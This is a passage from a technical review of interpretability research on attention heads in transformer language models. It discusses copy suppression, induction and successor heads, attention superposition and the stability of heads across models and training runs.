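Real heads have too many weights for this calculation, so the researchers estimate λ by making small random changes to the weights, in a way that favours low loss, and measuring how much the loss rises on average. They did this throughout training and grouped the heads by the shape of their λ curves. The groups matched the heads' types, which the researchers had identified separately using attention patterns and other tests. Among heads in the second layer, those with simple algorithms, such as induction or bracket matching, ended training with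 low λ. Heads that had memorised many common combinations of three or four tokens ended with high λ.

Researchers can also measure the loss on a particular kind of text. The two induction heads, L1H6 and L1H7, had almost the same coefficient on general text, but L1H6 had a clearly higher one on computer code. This suggested that L1H6 had partly specialised in patterns common in code, a hypothesis the researchers could test by ablation. It also led them to check the passages with punctuation and special characters.

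The coefficient measures how complex a head is, but a researcher still needs another method to find out what the head does. The type for memorised combinations also included heads that fit no other type, so the match between curves and types is less informative for those heads. The estimate assumes that the model has reached a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Nobody knows the true values for transformers, and Wang, Hoogland and colleagues trust the order of the heads more than the numbers.

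*Structural Inference* (2025) develops a related measure, called susceptibility, of how a head responds to a small change in the mix of training text. The response should be small when the added text resembles the original mix. Researchers can also calculate susceptibilities for individual tokens and read the tokens to which a head is most sensitive. This brings the method closer to describing a function, although someone still has to find the pattern in those tokens.

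### Starting from the best possible predictor

Nobody knows what an ideal model would predict on ordinary text, but a researcher can sometimes work this out exactly for artificial data. The researcher can then ask which heads a model would need to compute those predictions.

Markov chains are a simple case. In a Markov chain, the next token depends only on the current one. Suppose every text has its own chain, with probabilities drawn afresh so that all possible sets are equally likely in advance. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the best estimate of the probability that B comes after A is

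(times B has followed A so far + 1) / (times any token has followed A so far + V)

With two tokens in the vocabulary, if A has occurred four times and B has followed it three times, the predicted probability that B follows the next A is 4/6, or about 0.67. The prediction starts at 0.5 and changes as evidence comes in, which is an example of belief updating. A head that attended equally to every token that had followed an earlier A would supply the raw share, 0.75, and some other part of the model would have to move it towards 0.5. From this objective, we would therefore expect a kind of induction head that averages over all the earlier occurrences instead of copying from one.

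*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) gives a full theory for a different kind of data. Each sequence consists of vectors of random noise, one of which also contains a signal, and the model has to output that vector. The signal's direction varies between sequences but is always a combination of a few fixed directions. The ideal predictor averages the vectors, weighting each by the probability that it contains the signal, which is close to what an attention head does.

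Their equations for how the heads change during training closely match simulations. When the signal has a non-zero average, training has two phases. All the heads first move together towards that average direction. They begin to differ only after a time that grows with the logarithm of the vectors' dimension. In one simulation with 10,000 dimensions, the first phase took about one unit of time and specialisation began at about ten. The heads then learn the remaining directions one after another, starting with the one along which the signal varies most.

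With ordinary softmax attention, the heads learn mixtures of the separate directions in the data rather than one direction each. If there are two directions, for example, four heads can learn the four combinations of plus and minus. When Sagitova and colleagues changed the softmax so that all the heads shared one normalisation, the heads tended to learn single directions instead. They saw the same contrast with images of handwritten digits, where ordinary heads mixed several digits and the modified heads each learned a different one. Whether a head has one clean function can therefore depend on the architecture as well as the data.

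An invented example shows why the normalisation matters. Suppose the signal points either forwards or backwards along one direction, and two heads look for one each. In a sequence of three positions, the first contains a backward signal of −3, and the others have values of 0:

| | First position | Second position | Third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head looking for a forward signal | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
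| Head looking for a backward signal | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average of the two heads | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Shared normalisation | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The first head has no match, but its attention weights must still sum to one, so it adds noise. With shared normalisation, the head with the strong match outweighs it. Sagitova and colleagues prove that shared normalisation can match the ideal predictor when the signal has a limited number of possible directions and there is a head for each.

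This model is much simpler than a language model, with one attention layer, no residual stream, and queries that don't depend on the text. Its heads only have to find a vector, so there is no later prediction for them to correct, and nothing like copy suppression could appear. Some conclusions also depend on the set-up. Surplus heads do lasting harm in this model, but Sagitova and colleagues note that such heads are eventually harmless in a comparable theory of learning from examples.

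Knowing the best predictor also isn't enough to infer what each head will do. Urdshals and Urdshals trained list-sorting models on the same objective, but only some developed a suppressing head.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues brought this approach closer to real text by using a one-layer transformer, trained on ordinary text, to define the data. The best predictor of that data was therefore the one-layer model itself. They then measured how much information the heads of their two-layer model held about the one-layer model's simpler predictions. Midway through training, this amount began to fall in some first-layer heads while it was still rising in the second layer. This led them to evidence that heads in the two layers work together to predict longer combinations of tokens.

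### Having a language model write the description

All of these methods need a person or a model to look at a list of tokens, passages or attention patterns and say what they have in common. GPT-4o did this for the weight tables in MAPS. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, describes an earlier method that starts with a neuron that predicts a particular token. The method finds prompts that strongly activate the neuron, traces which heads are responsible for the activation, and generates explanations for them. It can only describe heads that feed into the chosen neurons.

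Hayes and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to write the Python programs that stood in for heads' attention patterns. For each head, it saw the strongest 2.5% of attention weights on a sample of simple stories, wrote a program, and revised it once after seeing its best and worst results. Describing all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150. The score for each program was

overlap = Σ min(real weight, predicted weight) / Σ max(real weight, predicted weight)

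If a head divides its attention 0.8 and 0.2 between two tokens and the program predicts 0.5 and 0.5, the overlap is 0.7 / 1.3, or 54%. Choosing the best program in the collection for each head gave an average overlap of 69% for GPT-2 Small and 79% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

Those averages probably overstate how much the programs explain, because many of GPT-2's heads attend mostly to the first token, and a program that does the same will score well. Replacing 30% to 40% of heads with programs did little harm on question-answering benchmarks. But in GPT-2, deleting the same heads worked about as well as replacing them until roughly half of them were gone. The programs also predict only where a head attends, so each would need an account of what the head writes.

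Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, cover more of the head. They split its QK matrix into pairs of directions:

W_QK = Σ λ_i · q_i · k_iᵀ

The head attends strongly from one position to another when the first position's internal state lies along some q_i, the second's lies along the matching k_i, and the strength λ_i is large. A similar decomposition of the OV matrix gives the directions that the head picks up and passes on. Cho and colleagues took the three strongest of each kind for every head in Llama 3.2-1B and had a language model describe the text that activates them. Because they used Llama's internal states, the descriptions, unlike a table of tokens, can include what context adds to a word.

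In head L11H25, one query direction responded to festivals, and the matching key direction responded to months, holidays and seasonal events. When a text mentions Halloween and later a pumpkin, the head attends from "pumpkin" back to "Halloween". Setting the λ of this pair of directions to zero weakened that attention. Another pair in the same head responded to places, for example in phrases where a place name follows "from", so a single label would not have covered everything the head does.

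*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses a related pipeline to describe signals within heads. For each signal, it collects the 40 pairs of tokens that drive the signal most strongly in a sample of 10,000 texts, and an open language model summarises them in one description. Using only the strongest examples has the same main weakness as ranking text by loss, since the description may not fit the many places where the signal is weak.

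Automated descriptions are also easy to overrate. Cho and colleagues scored theirs by whether another passage's activation could be predicted from the description. All four directions in the festival example scored at least 0.93 out of 1, where guessing would score 0.143, but many other directions scored zero. They warn that even high scores don't show that the directions mean anything, because earlier studies got plausible descriptions even for random features. They rely on the ablations to show that a direction matters, but they report these for individual examples, so the results don't show how much of what L11H25 does on ordinary text is related to festivals.

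## Is a single head the right unit to explain?

Head L11H25 in Llama 3.2-1B links pumpkins to Halloween, but it also responds to places. L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B produces successors and helps with acronyms and copying. If most heads are like this, a typical head may have no single function to find. Several heads may also share one function, so that none of them makes sense alone. In either case, researchers would need to divide the model up differently, no matter how good their methods for describing individual heads became.

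### How many heads do one thing?

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to answer this for all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small. For each layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder to rebuild the outputs of the layer's 12 heads, laid end to end as 768 numbers, from a small set of active features. In a two-layer model they also studied, one such feature is active when induction suggests that "board" comes next.

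Each feature is a direction in those 768 numbers, so it divides into 12 slices, one for each head. The researchers used the lengths of the slices to estimate how much of a feature belongs to head k:

share of head k = length of slice k / sum of the lengths of all 12 slices

If three slices have lengths of 6, 3 and 1 and the rest are zero, the first head's share is 60%. For each head, the researchers took the ten features in which it had the highest share and read the text that activated them. They counted the head as a candidate for a single role if all ten features were closely related. Only 14 of the 144 heads passed, or about 10%, which suggests that the other 130 do at least two different things.

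The researchers checked one of those 130 heads, L10H2, without the autoencoder. Its top features suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and predicts the jumble of characters at the end of a web address. They wrote prompts for both tasks and ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time. Ablating L10H2 raised the loss most on both. This head is also one of the backup name movers from the task about Anna and Tom. Copying digits and copying names could be the same function, but the characters in a new web address don't appear earlier in the text, so the head can't be copying them.

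The 10% figure could be too low. A head's role may be too abstract to recognise from ten examples, as Kissane and colleagues acknowledge. If the top features of a copy suppression head were about companies, cities and drugs, someone reading them for subject matter might see three unrelated roles. The autoencoder may also have learned some features that don't correspond to anything the model does.

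It could also be too high. The ranking favours features that belong mostly to one head, so anything a head does jointly with others is unlikely to reach its top ten. The ranking also doesn't account for how often a feature is active or how much it affects the loss. A head could have ten matching features and still mostly do something else.

Such a count also ignores how often a head does each thing. A head that did one thing 95% of the time and something else 5% of the time could fail the test despite having a clear main function. The 10% figure is therefore compatible with many more heads having one main function.

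### Two heads in a larger model

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, studied a few heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 using an interactive tool that shows what a head does across a broad sample of text. One is an early head that researchers already knew from a study of how the model decides when to start a new line. It attends from one line break to the previous one and helps to work out the width of the line. On general text, it also attends between the pieces of a long word, such as "interpret" and "ability", and between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776".

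Luger and colleagues tested whether those three behaviours were really one, which could happen if the head's matrices turned all these tokens into similar vectors. They collected the head's queries, keys and outputs at the pairs of tokens where it wrote most, and plotted them along their main directions of variation. The behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots, and together they covered most of the examples. But the researchers can identify a behaviour without knowing the rule behind it. When they tried one year after another in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, and they don't know why it stops there.

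The second head looked just as mixed at first but may have only one role. In multiple-choice questions, it attends to the correct answer and copies its label. On other text, it finds the relevant words in a dialogue or the right label for a passage's sentiment. Different features are active in each case, and they are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps many of them close together. The head therefore treats them all as roughly "content that the model has marked as relevant". A researcher who only listed the features would probably have counted several functions.

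Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this head has a single role, but they aren't fully convinced. They looked at only a handful of examples, and their description is too loose to check against every passage. This is a common difficulty in counting functions, because a vague enough description can make almost any head look as if it does one thing.

### Counting by attention

Oskin's census of Mistral-7B covers all 1,024 heads, so it looks like stronger evidence that heads are mixtures. Oskin sorted each head's attention, excluding attention to sinks, into twelve kinds of target, such as the previous token or a distant content word. In the median head, the most common kind received only 23% of that attention. Oskin classed 1,005 heads as diffuse, 18 as mixed and one as nearly pure.

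The result depends heavily on the categories. When Oskin merged the twelve categories into four broader families, 191 heads became nearly pure, because they attend almost entirely to nearby tokens of one kind or another. There are also clear exceptions to the general picture, such as L18H0, which acts as an induction head should by giving about half of its attention to tokens that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.

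Most of the categories also describe where a token is, while a head's function may depend on something other than position. In "All's fair in love and", L10H7 attends to the previous token. In the example about Adobe users, it attends to a token several positions back, and in a long article it could attend to a name from an earlier paragraph. A census like Oskin's would put these cases in three categories, although the head does the same thing each time.

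Attention shares also can't show how much a head affects the prediction, because that depends on the head's output. Oskin's data hint at this. About half of the attention outside sinks went to the current token or one of the 64 before it. But when Oskin used heads' targets to help a simple predictor guess the next word, the heads that attend most to the previous token improved its agreement with the model by at most 0.08 percentage points, compared with about 1.6 for the heads that look up earlier occurrences of the current word. The previous-token heads may still be useful for gathering information for later layers.

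### Three functions in two heads

A mixed head is awkward to describe, but everything it does is in one place. The second possibility, that heads share functions, is a bigger problem for anyone who studies heads one at a time.

An invented example with the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" shows how it could happen. A single head that handles both phrases also promotes "keep in bay", but two heads can avoid this mistake and also handle a third phrase, "keep under wraps". Head 1 attends to "keep" from "in" and "under", and head 2 attends to it from "at" and "under". Head 1 adds 2 to the logit of "mind", adds 1 to the logit of "wraps", and subtracts 1 from the logit of "bay". Head 2 does the same with "mind" and "bay" swapped.

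| Text so far | Heads that attend to "keep" | Change for "mind" | Change for "bay" | Change for "wraps" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep in | Head 1 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| keep at | Head 2 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| keep under | Both | +1 | +1 | +2 |

The right word comes out ahead by 1 in every row, yet neither head alone favours "wraps". Someone who studied only head 1 would conclude that it promotes "mind" after "keep", even after "keep under", where "mind" is wrong. The arrangement also gives "wraps" an unwanted boost in the first two rows.

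Researchers call this attention superposition. A model stores more functions than it has heads by giving each function its own combination of heads. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) reported it in one-layer transformers trained on artificial sequences, where certain words predicted others much as in these phrases. When there were more incompatible patterns than heads, the models spread each pattern over at least two heads. Anthropic later noted that the task was easier than it had thought, since one copying head and one head that opposes copying can solve it exactly.

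In a second toy model, from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), five functions had to share two heads, and they formed a geometric pattern. But this model was given the attention patterns and only had to learn how to combine them, whereas a real head has to compute its own from queries and keys. The effect also mostly disappeared when each function wrote to many directions instead of a few.

### Do real models do this?

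Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, looked for superposition in an 18-layer language model. They trained a substitute for an attention layer. The substitute had 100,000 features, each of which carried one kind of information between positions and could use any weighted mixture of the real heads' attention patterns. A second version, in which each feature had to use a single head, needed two to four times as many active features to match the layer's output equally well, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

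Jermyn and colleagues also found signs of sharing across layers. One autoencoder trained on heads from layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate ones. They concluded that superposition occurs across both heads and layers, but asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

A simpler explanation could account for at least some of this. If two heads do nearly the same job, a feature that draws on both will fit better than one restricted to either. Jermyn and colleagues chose layers 4 and 10 because those layers had the clearest induction heads, so some overlap was likely. Heads with similar jobs are redundant, but each can still be understood on its own, unlike the two heads in the "keep" example.

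In later, more cautious work from Anthropic, Luger and colleagues suspect that heads share some functions, but they report no confirmed example in a real language model. They want an example of a behaviour that is hard to see in any one head but clear when several are viewed together.

They also point out that a head can perform several functions without superposition. A head in GPT-2 Small writes into a 64-dimensional space, so it can use different directions for different functions, and later components can distinguish them. An MLP neuron writes in only one direction, so if it has two meanings, later components need other neurons to determine which one applies. Most heads may therefore perform several functions but share few of them. If so, researchers could divide each head into parts without regrouping those parts across heads. We don't know how common this is.

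### Smaller and different units

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces each attention layer with thousands of much simpler heads. Each small head reads one direction from the residual stream and writes one direction to it. The heads are trained so that their combined output matches the original layer's as closely as possible. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 of them replace a layer's 12 original heads, and only the 64 most active write anything at a given position.

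Many of the resulting units look like narrower versions of known heads, such as units for induction on surnames, for induction on "you", and for abbreviations in brackets. Others retrieve numbers in arithmetic. When Llama-3.1-8B reads "36+62=", three units respond to the first number. One covers numbers from 27 to 43, another those ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third those ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. He and colleagues also found units that attend to words about one topic, such as the presidency, from every later position in a sentence. These units are better evidence for topic gathering than general attention to distant content words, although what they contribute to the prediction is still a hypothesis.

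About a quarter of the units correspond to more than one original head. He et al. consider this evidence of superposition, but their main example is ambiguous. The induction unit for "you" draws almost equally on L5H0 and L5H7, which are both induction heads and may be doing the same job.

The method also still has some of the structure of heads. Performance dropped when He and colleagues simplified the QK circuits, so they kept the circuits at full size and had each group of 64 units share one. Each group is almost an ordinary head, except that only some of its output directions are active at a time. Most of the units never became active.

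Another approach keeps the real heads but explains their attention through features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, introduced a version of it at Anthropic. If a sparse autoencoder represents the stream at each position as a sum of features, a head's attention score becomes a sum over pairs of them:

score(i, j) = Σ f_a(i) · f_b(j) · (d_aᵀ · W_QK · d_b)

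The sum runs over every pair of features a and b. Here f_a(i) is how active feature a is at position i, and d_a is its direction in the stream. The largest terms show which pairs of features made the head attend from i to j. (The formula leaves out the autoencoder's errors.)

Luger and colleagues used such pairs to study a head in the middle layers of Claude Haiku 3.5 that often attends between places and people. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one city was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the others. The head seems to attend to things that don't belong together, but this rule didn't explain many examples from ordinary text.

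In one of those examples, a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, which looked like nonsense. The pairs of features showed that an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a", so the later head's input contained a mismatch between two countries. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08, which no account based only on the words could have predicted.

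*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* pursues the same goal by splitting a head's space of queries and keys into a few interpretable parts. Both approaches still treat the head as the component that attends, and use features to describe it.

Parameter decomposition ignores heads. It writes the model's weights as a sum of many components, trained so that the model needs only a few of them on any one input. In the original version, a component can include parts of several heads and MLPs in different layers. The first studies, from 2025, recovered the mechanisms of small artificial networks. These networks are a fair test because their mechanisms were already known, but they are much simpler than a language model.

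Researchers at OpenAI changed the model itself, and in 2025 they described transformers trained with almost all of their weights set to zero, so that each component connects to only a few others. For simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark, they found much smaller circuits than in ordinary models. These circuits make the new models easier to understand, but they don't show what a head in GPT-2 Small does.

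Smaller units aren't always better. Li and Subramani repeated their comparison of six tasks using individual MLP neurons in place of whole heads and MLP layers. The resulting circuits were more specific to their tasks, since ablating a task's own neurons did far more damage than ablating another task's. But the shared circuit for a task covered only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example, compared with about 80% to 90% when they used whole components, so there was hardly any common mechanism to describe. They didn't divide the heads, but doing so could lead to a similar trade-off.

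### The case for heads

The division into heads is part of the model's architecture. Each head has its own softmax, so positions compete for attention only within a head. A researcher who wants to know why the model attended to "love" from "and" has to look at the queries and keys of a particular head. Autoencoders trained on attention outputs don't explain this, because those outputs are computed after the attention weights are set.

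Ablating a head also removes exactly what it contributes, whereas an autoencoder only approximates the layer's attention output. When Kissane and colleagues replaced the attention output of layer 10 with their autoencoder's reconstruction, this did 15% as much damage as setting the output to zero would. The reconstruction could therefore be missing some of what L10H7 does.

Very small units are also a poor fit for some functions. A unit that writes in only one direction can't copy or suppress whatever token it attends to. It can make "board" more likely or "Adobe" less likely, but copying or suppressing tokens in general takes a separate unit for each token or group of similar tokens. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features of the form "this token is next by induction". Luger and colleagues make the same criticism of current methods, which split succession and induction into many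 pieces when each might be easier to understand as a single behaviour.

Copy suppression is a good example. He and colleagues found a unit in Pythia-160M that attends to an earlier subject and makes the model less likely to repeat it. Their method doesn't start from the original heads, so this result is encouraging, although they were looking for known behaviours. But the general rule is easier to see in L10H7, because McDougall and colleagues could state it for almost the entire vocabulary with the head's matrices and the model's embeddings, without first learning a new set of features.

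The smaller units can still improve a description of a head. GPT-2 Small has two induction heads in layer 5, L5H1 and L5H5, which look redundant. The features from Kissane and colleagues' autoencoder suggested that L5H1 needs a longer match. To test this, they took passages where at least two tokens in a row had occurred before, and changed one so that only one token still matched. L5H1's average attention to the token that should come next fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's was still 0.43. The two heads have similar effects, but L5H1 needs a longer match to produce them.

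### Is L10H7 typical?

A single head is almost certainly not the right unit to explain. L10H7 had already stood out as a negative name mover before McDougall and colleagues studied it, and L12H0 was by far the strongest successor head in its model. The heads with published explanations are therefore mostly extreme cases, and even L12H0 turned out to perform a mixture of functions.

L10H7 is also unusually easy to interpret because it mostly affects the logits directly. A head in layer 3 could have an equally simple function but write information for later heads to use, and a table of tokens might not reveal that function. Some heads that seem to have no clear role may just be harder to interpret.

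Even L10H7 doesn't fully account for copy suppression in GPT-2 Small, because L11H10 adjusts to what L10H7 has already suppressed. A full account has to include both heads, but the sharing is mild, since each head can be understood alone.

L10H7 shows that a head can have one dominant function over general text, but a single case can't show how many other heads do. The best available count is 14 candidates out of 144, and the test behind it could make that number too high or too low. A fairer estimate would come from choosing heads at random and measuring how much of each head's effect its best description explains. It would also need to cover other models, since McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Llama-2.

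## Do the same functions appear in larger and different models?

L10H7 could be an accident of one training run. But if the training objective creates a need for copy suppression, other models trained to predict text should develop it too.

This argument only goes so far, because the loss depends on a model's predictions, however the model arrives at them. A model could correct excessive copying with MLP neurons, or learn to copy more selectively, and have no suppressing head at all. When researchers say that a kind of head is "universal", they could mean any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence:

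- Different models have heads with the same function. For copy suppression, this means a head that lowers the logit of a token the model is about to repeat. Measuring heads' outputs on general text is enough to test this.
- The same mechanism performs the function. The head has to attend to the token because the model is predicting it, which takes interventions or an analysis of the weights to establish.
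- Different models give the function the same share of their heads. If two of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads suppress copies, a model with 1,024 heads should have about 14 that do. Testing this means scoring every head by the same standard.

The same function can appear in different models without the same mechanism. Urdshals and Urdshals trained list-sorting models with heads that suppress whatever they attend to, but these heads run in parallel with the copying head, so they can't respond to its prediction.

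### Copy suppression outside GPT-2 Small

The best evidence that the mechanism recurs comes from GPT-2 Medium. McDougall and colleagues had used L10H7's weights to test whether a prediction of a token matches that token in the text. They ran the same test on every head in the larger model. The two heads that stood out most were among the three that most strongly lower the model's prediction of the right name in the indirect object identification (IOI) task, so a test that uses no text picked out heads that also behave like suppressors. But GPT-2 Medium is closely related to GPT-2 Small, with the same vocabulary and training text, and the test covers only the attention half of the mechanism.

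The Pythia models are less closely related. They have separate embedding and unembedding matrices and were trained without dropout. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in these models, at sizes up to about 6 billion parameters, but it was weaker. Copy suppression therefore requires neither dropout nor a shared matrix, although a shared matrix might strengthen it.

In the published version of the paper, McDougall and colleagues also scored the heads of Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters for copy suppression on web text. Both models had suppressing heads. The clearest were L26H28 in the 7-billion model and L30H24 in the 13-billion model. These heads had much smaller direct effects than the strongest heads in GPT-2. Some suppressed copies on web text but not on repeated random tokens.

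On the IOI task, the heads' direct effects in Llama-2 were smaller still, and the heads no longer divided into those that support the right name and those that oppose it. McDougall and colleagues suggest that larger models do the task differently, perhaps without attending directly to the right name. A researcher who knew only about the negative name movers and used the same task to look for them in Llama-2 would probably have concluded that larger models don't have suppressing heads.

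McDougall and colleagues explain the weaker effects by suggesting that models with more heads spread each behaviour over more of them. Larger models may also copy more accurately and so have less to suppress. Suppose the strongest suppressor in a small model lowers a copied token's logit by 1.5, and the strongest in a large model lowers it by 0.2. If nine other heads in the large model also lower it by 0.2 each, the total is 2.0 and the suppression is only more spread out. If no other head lowers it, the large model suppresses copies much less. Adding up the effects of all the heads would help decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't report that total.

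The Llama-2 results support the claim about function but provide little evidence about mechanism. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand the mechanism of copy suppression in larger models. They also report no figure for these models comparable to the 76.9% for L10H7, so we don't know whether copy suppression is the main function of L26H28 or one of many.

### A more recent study of suppressing heads

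Dahiya and Blondin studied how suppression develops in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Early in training, all three temporarily prefer the wrong name on the IOI task because some heads have learned to copy the repeated name. At its lowest point, the 160M model chose the right name on only 31.7% of prompts. Nine other training runs of the same model, with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, all fell below 50% too.

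In each finished model, Dahiya and Blondin identified the head that did most to lower the repeated name's logit. In the 160M model, this head did almost nothing at the low point, when it gave the repeated name less than 1% of its attention. They copied the finished head's weights into the early model. Across the three sizes, this change alone produced 35% to 68% of the improvement in logit difference that the model would make by the end of training.

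This is good evidence that the same function recurs across the three models, at least on this task. The finished head worked when transplanted into the early model, so whatever triggers it must already be present there. The trigger could be the prediction of the repeated name, which the early model already makes, or a signal that the name has occurred twice. The results fit both explanations, because on IOI prompts the name that the early model wrongly predicts is always the repeated one.

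Dahiya and Blondin found related reversals in two GPT-2 training runs and in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, but they don't assume that the same circuit is responsible. Their study is from 2026, but the models are older, so it doesn't show whether models released in 2025 or 2026 have suppressing heads.

### Induction and successor heads

The evidence for recurrence across models is strongest for induction heads. Researchers have found them in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama-2 and Mistral-7B, among others. Xu looked for them in models with 51 million to 1 billion parameters, and in one with 7 billion that uses only 1 billion for each token. Xu reports that a circuit of three to six induction heads was causally necessary in every model.

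The causal part of that claim is weaker than it sounds for the billion-parameter models. Xu's test put a random pair of tokens in a long stretch of filler, repeated the first token at the end, and checked whether the model predicted the second. Before any ablation, Pythia 1B was right 4.05% of the time, OLMo 1B 1.00% and OLMoE 4.80%. Ablating the induction heads removed most or all of this already low accuracy. The attention pattern clearly recurs in these models, but the test is weaker evidence of how much they rely on it.

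The share of heads that do induction varies a lot between models. Xu needed six to eleven of Pythia 1B's 128 heads (about 5% to 9%) to capture nearly all of the effect on that test, but only two of OLMo's 256 and four of OLMoE's 256 (both less than 2%).

Successor heads also recur, though there is less evidence for this. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) reports that Gould and colleagues found them in GPT-2 Small, Pythia 410M and several other models. In Xu's own search, the top candidates in OLMo and OLMoE attend mostly to the current token, as Xu expected of successor heads, but the top candidate in Pythia 1B gives 91% of its attention to the previous token and only 7% to the current one.

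Xu concludes that Pythia's mechanism for succession is different. But the search used only attention, while a successor head is defined by turning "Monday" into "Tuesday". All five of OLMo's candidates are in the first layer, so they run before the MLP output that Gould and colleagues' successor heads use. They may not be successor heads, and the search could have missed some in Pythia 1B.

Results are more consistent across models when heads are tested by what they write. Elhelo and Geva searched six models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama-3.1 70B, for heads that implement relations such as country to capital. In every model, these heads were mostly in the middle and upper layers, and several relations appeared across the models. In smaller models, a single head tended to implement more relations, which fits McDougall and colleagues' view that functions are more spread out in larger models. The comparison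 isn't exact, because Elhelo and Geva usually counted a relation only if the right token was among a head's top ten, but allowed the top 25 in Llama-3.1 because of its larger vocabulary.

### One task, three models, different heads

If models have the same kinds of heads, we might expect them to do the same task in the same way. Xu tested this in three models of about a billion parameters (Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE) on four tasks: IOI, choosing a later year, continuing a series, and recalling which of two people lives in which city.

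Xu again selected groups of heads by where they attend, such as to the previous token or to the right name, and ablated each group. The table shows the group that mattered most in each case, with the change in accuracy in percentage points:

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Previous-token heads: −82 | Heads that attend to the repeated name: −32 | Heads that attend to the right name: −18 |
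| Later year | Heads that attend to the first year: −69 | No group had much effect | Previous-token heads: −6 |
| Next in a series | Heads that attend to the current item: −38 | Heads that attend to the current item: −81 | Previous-token heads: −58 |
| Who lives where | Heads that attend to the right city, without first-token heads: −16 | Previous-token heads: −32 | Previous-token heads: −38 |

Some of these differences are less clear than they look. Ablating random heads in the same layer lowered OLMo's accuracy on series by 57.5 points on average, so most of the 81-point drop isn't specific to the selected heads. Measuring only accuracy can also miss an effect. On the task about years, ablating the heads that attend to the first year barely changed OLMo's accuracy but reduced its average preference for correct years by about 2 logits.

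In the IOI row, all three models rank the right name above the wrong one on more than 99% of prompts, but each depends most on a different group of heads.

Xu also found that a head can attend to the right place without being useful. When Pythia 1B had to recall a city, ablating the five heads that seem to look it up raised accuracy from 49% to 86.4%. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token, and Xu thinks that what they write from there interferes with the answer. The "without first-token heads" entry in the table comes from repeating the selection with such heads excluded. The same exclusion didn't work in OLMo, where the resulting group had almost no effect.

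The result on IOI was similar. In Pythia 1B, ablating the five heads that attend most selectively to the right name *raised* accuracy by 7 points. Xu's explanation is that earlier heads have already computed the answer, so these heads only reflect it. But negative name movers in GPT-2 Small also attend to the right name, and they lower its logit. Xu's selection would group such heads with name movers, and removing both together could easily have a small net effect. To tell them apart, we would need to know what each head writes.

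These results are evidence against the idea that a task has the same circuit in every model. They are weaker evidence against general-purpose functions, because all three models have previous-token heads and induction heads but differ in how much each task depends on them. The models could contain similar heads and combine them differently.

One of Xu's background figures is doubtful. Xu reports that a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters prefers the right name on only 57% of prompts, and concludes that GPT-2 Small can't do the task. That conclusion contradicts the original IOI study, which found a circuit for the task in GPT-2 Small. The GPT-2 model in Xu's companion paper was a replica trained on different text, so the 57% may have been measured on the replica too.

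### How many heads attend to the first token?

Xu classed 53.9% of the heads in Pythia 1B as first-token heads, compared with 68.0% in OLMoE and 78.1% in OLMo. The share was 43.1% in the much smaller Pythia 160M. If these heads were all idle, researchers would have only about 22% of OLMo's heads to explain.

The classification is looser than that, because in a text of 256 tokens, the length Xu used in the companion study, the threshold of 30 times the even share is only about a tenth of the head's attention. Many of these heads probably spend most of their attention on the first token, but the class can also include heads that often do something else. In OLMo, all five heads that attend most to the correct city are in this class, and ablating three of them, one at a time, lowered accuracy by 6 to 17 points.

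Xu attributes the gap between Pythia and OLMo to their training data. But the two models also differ in architecture and in how they divide text into tokens, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

### Training the same model again

A stricter test of universality is to train models with the same architecture and data but different random initial weights. If a function doesn't recur across these models, the training objective can't require it.

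Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, did this for 26 configurations of GPT-type models. They trained most of them 50 times each, and the 12-layer GPT-2 Small design five times. For each head in one run, they found the head in the same layer of another run whose attention patterns were most similar:

stability of a head = average over other runs of (similarity to its best match in the same layer)

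Here similarity means the cosine similarity between the two heads' attention weights, averaged over a set of prompts. In an eight-layer model, average stability was about 1.0 in layer 1 but only 0.70 in layer 5. The middle layers were generally the least stable, and deeper models diverged more. Longer prompts also lowered stability. In the deeper layers, unstable heads tended to matter more to the model than stable heads in the same layers. Training with AdamW, a common method that includes weight decay, made heads considerably more stable.

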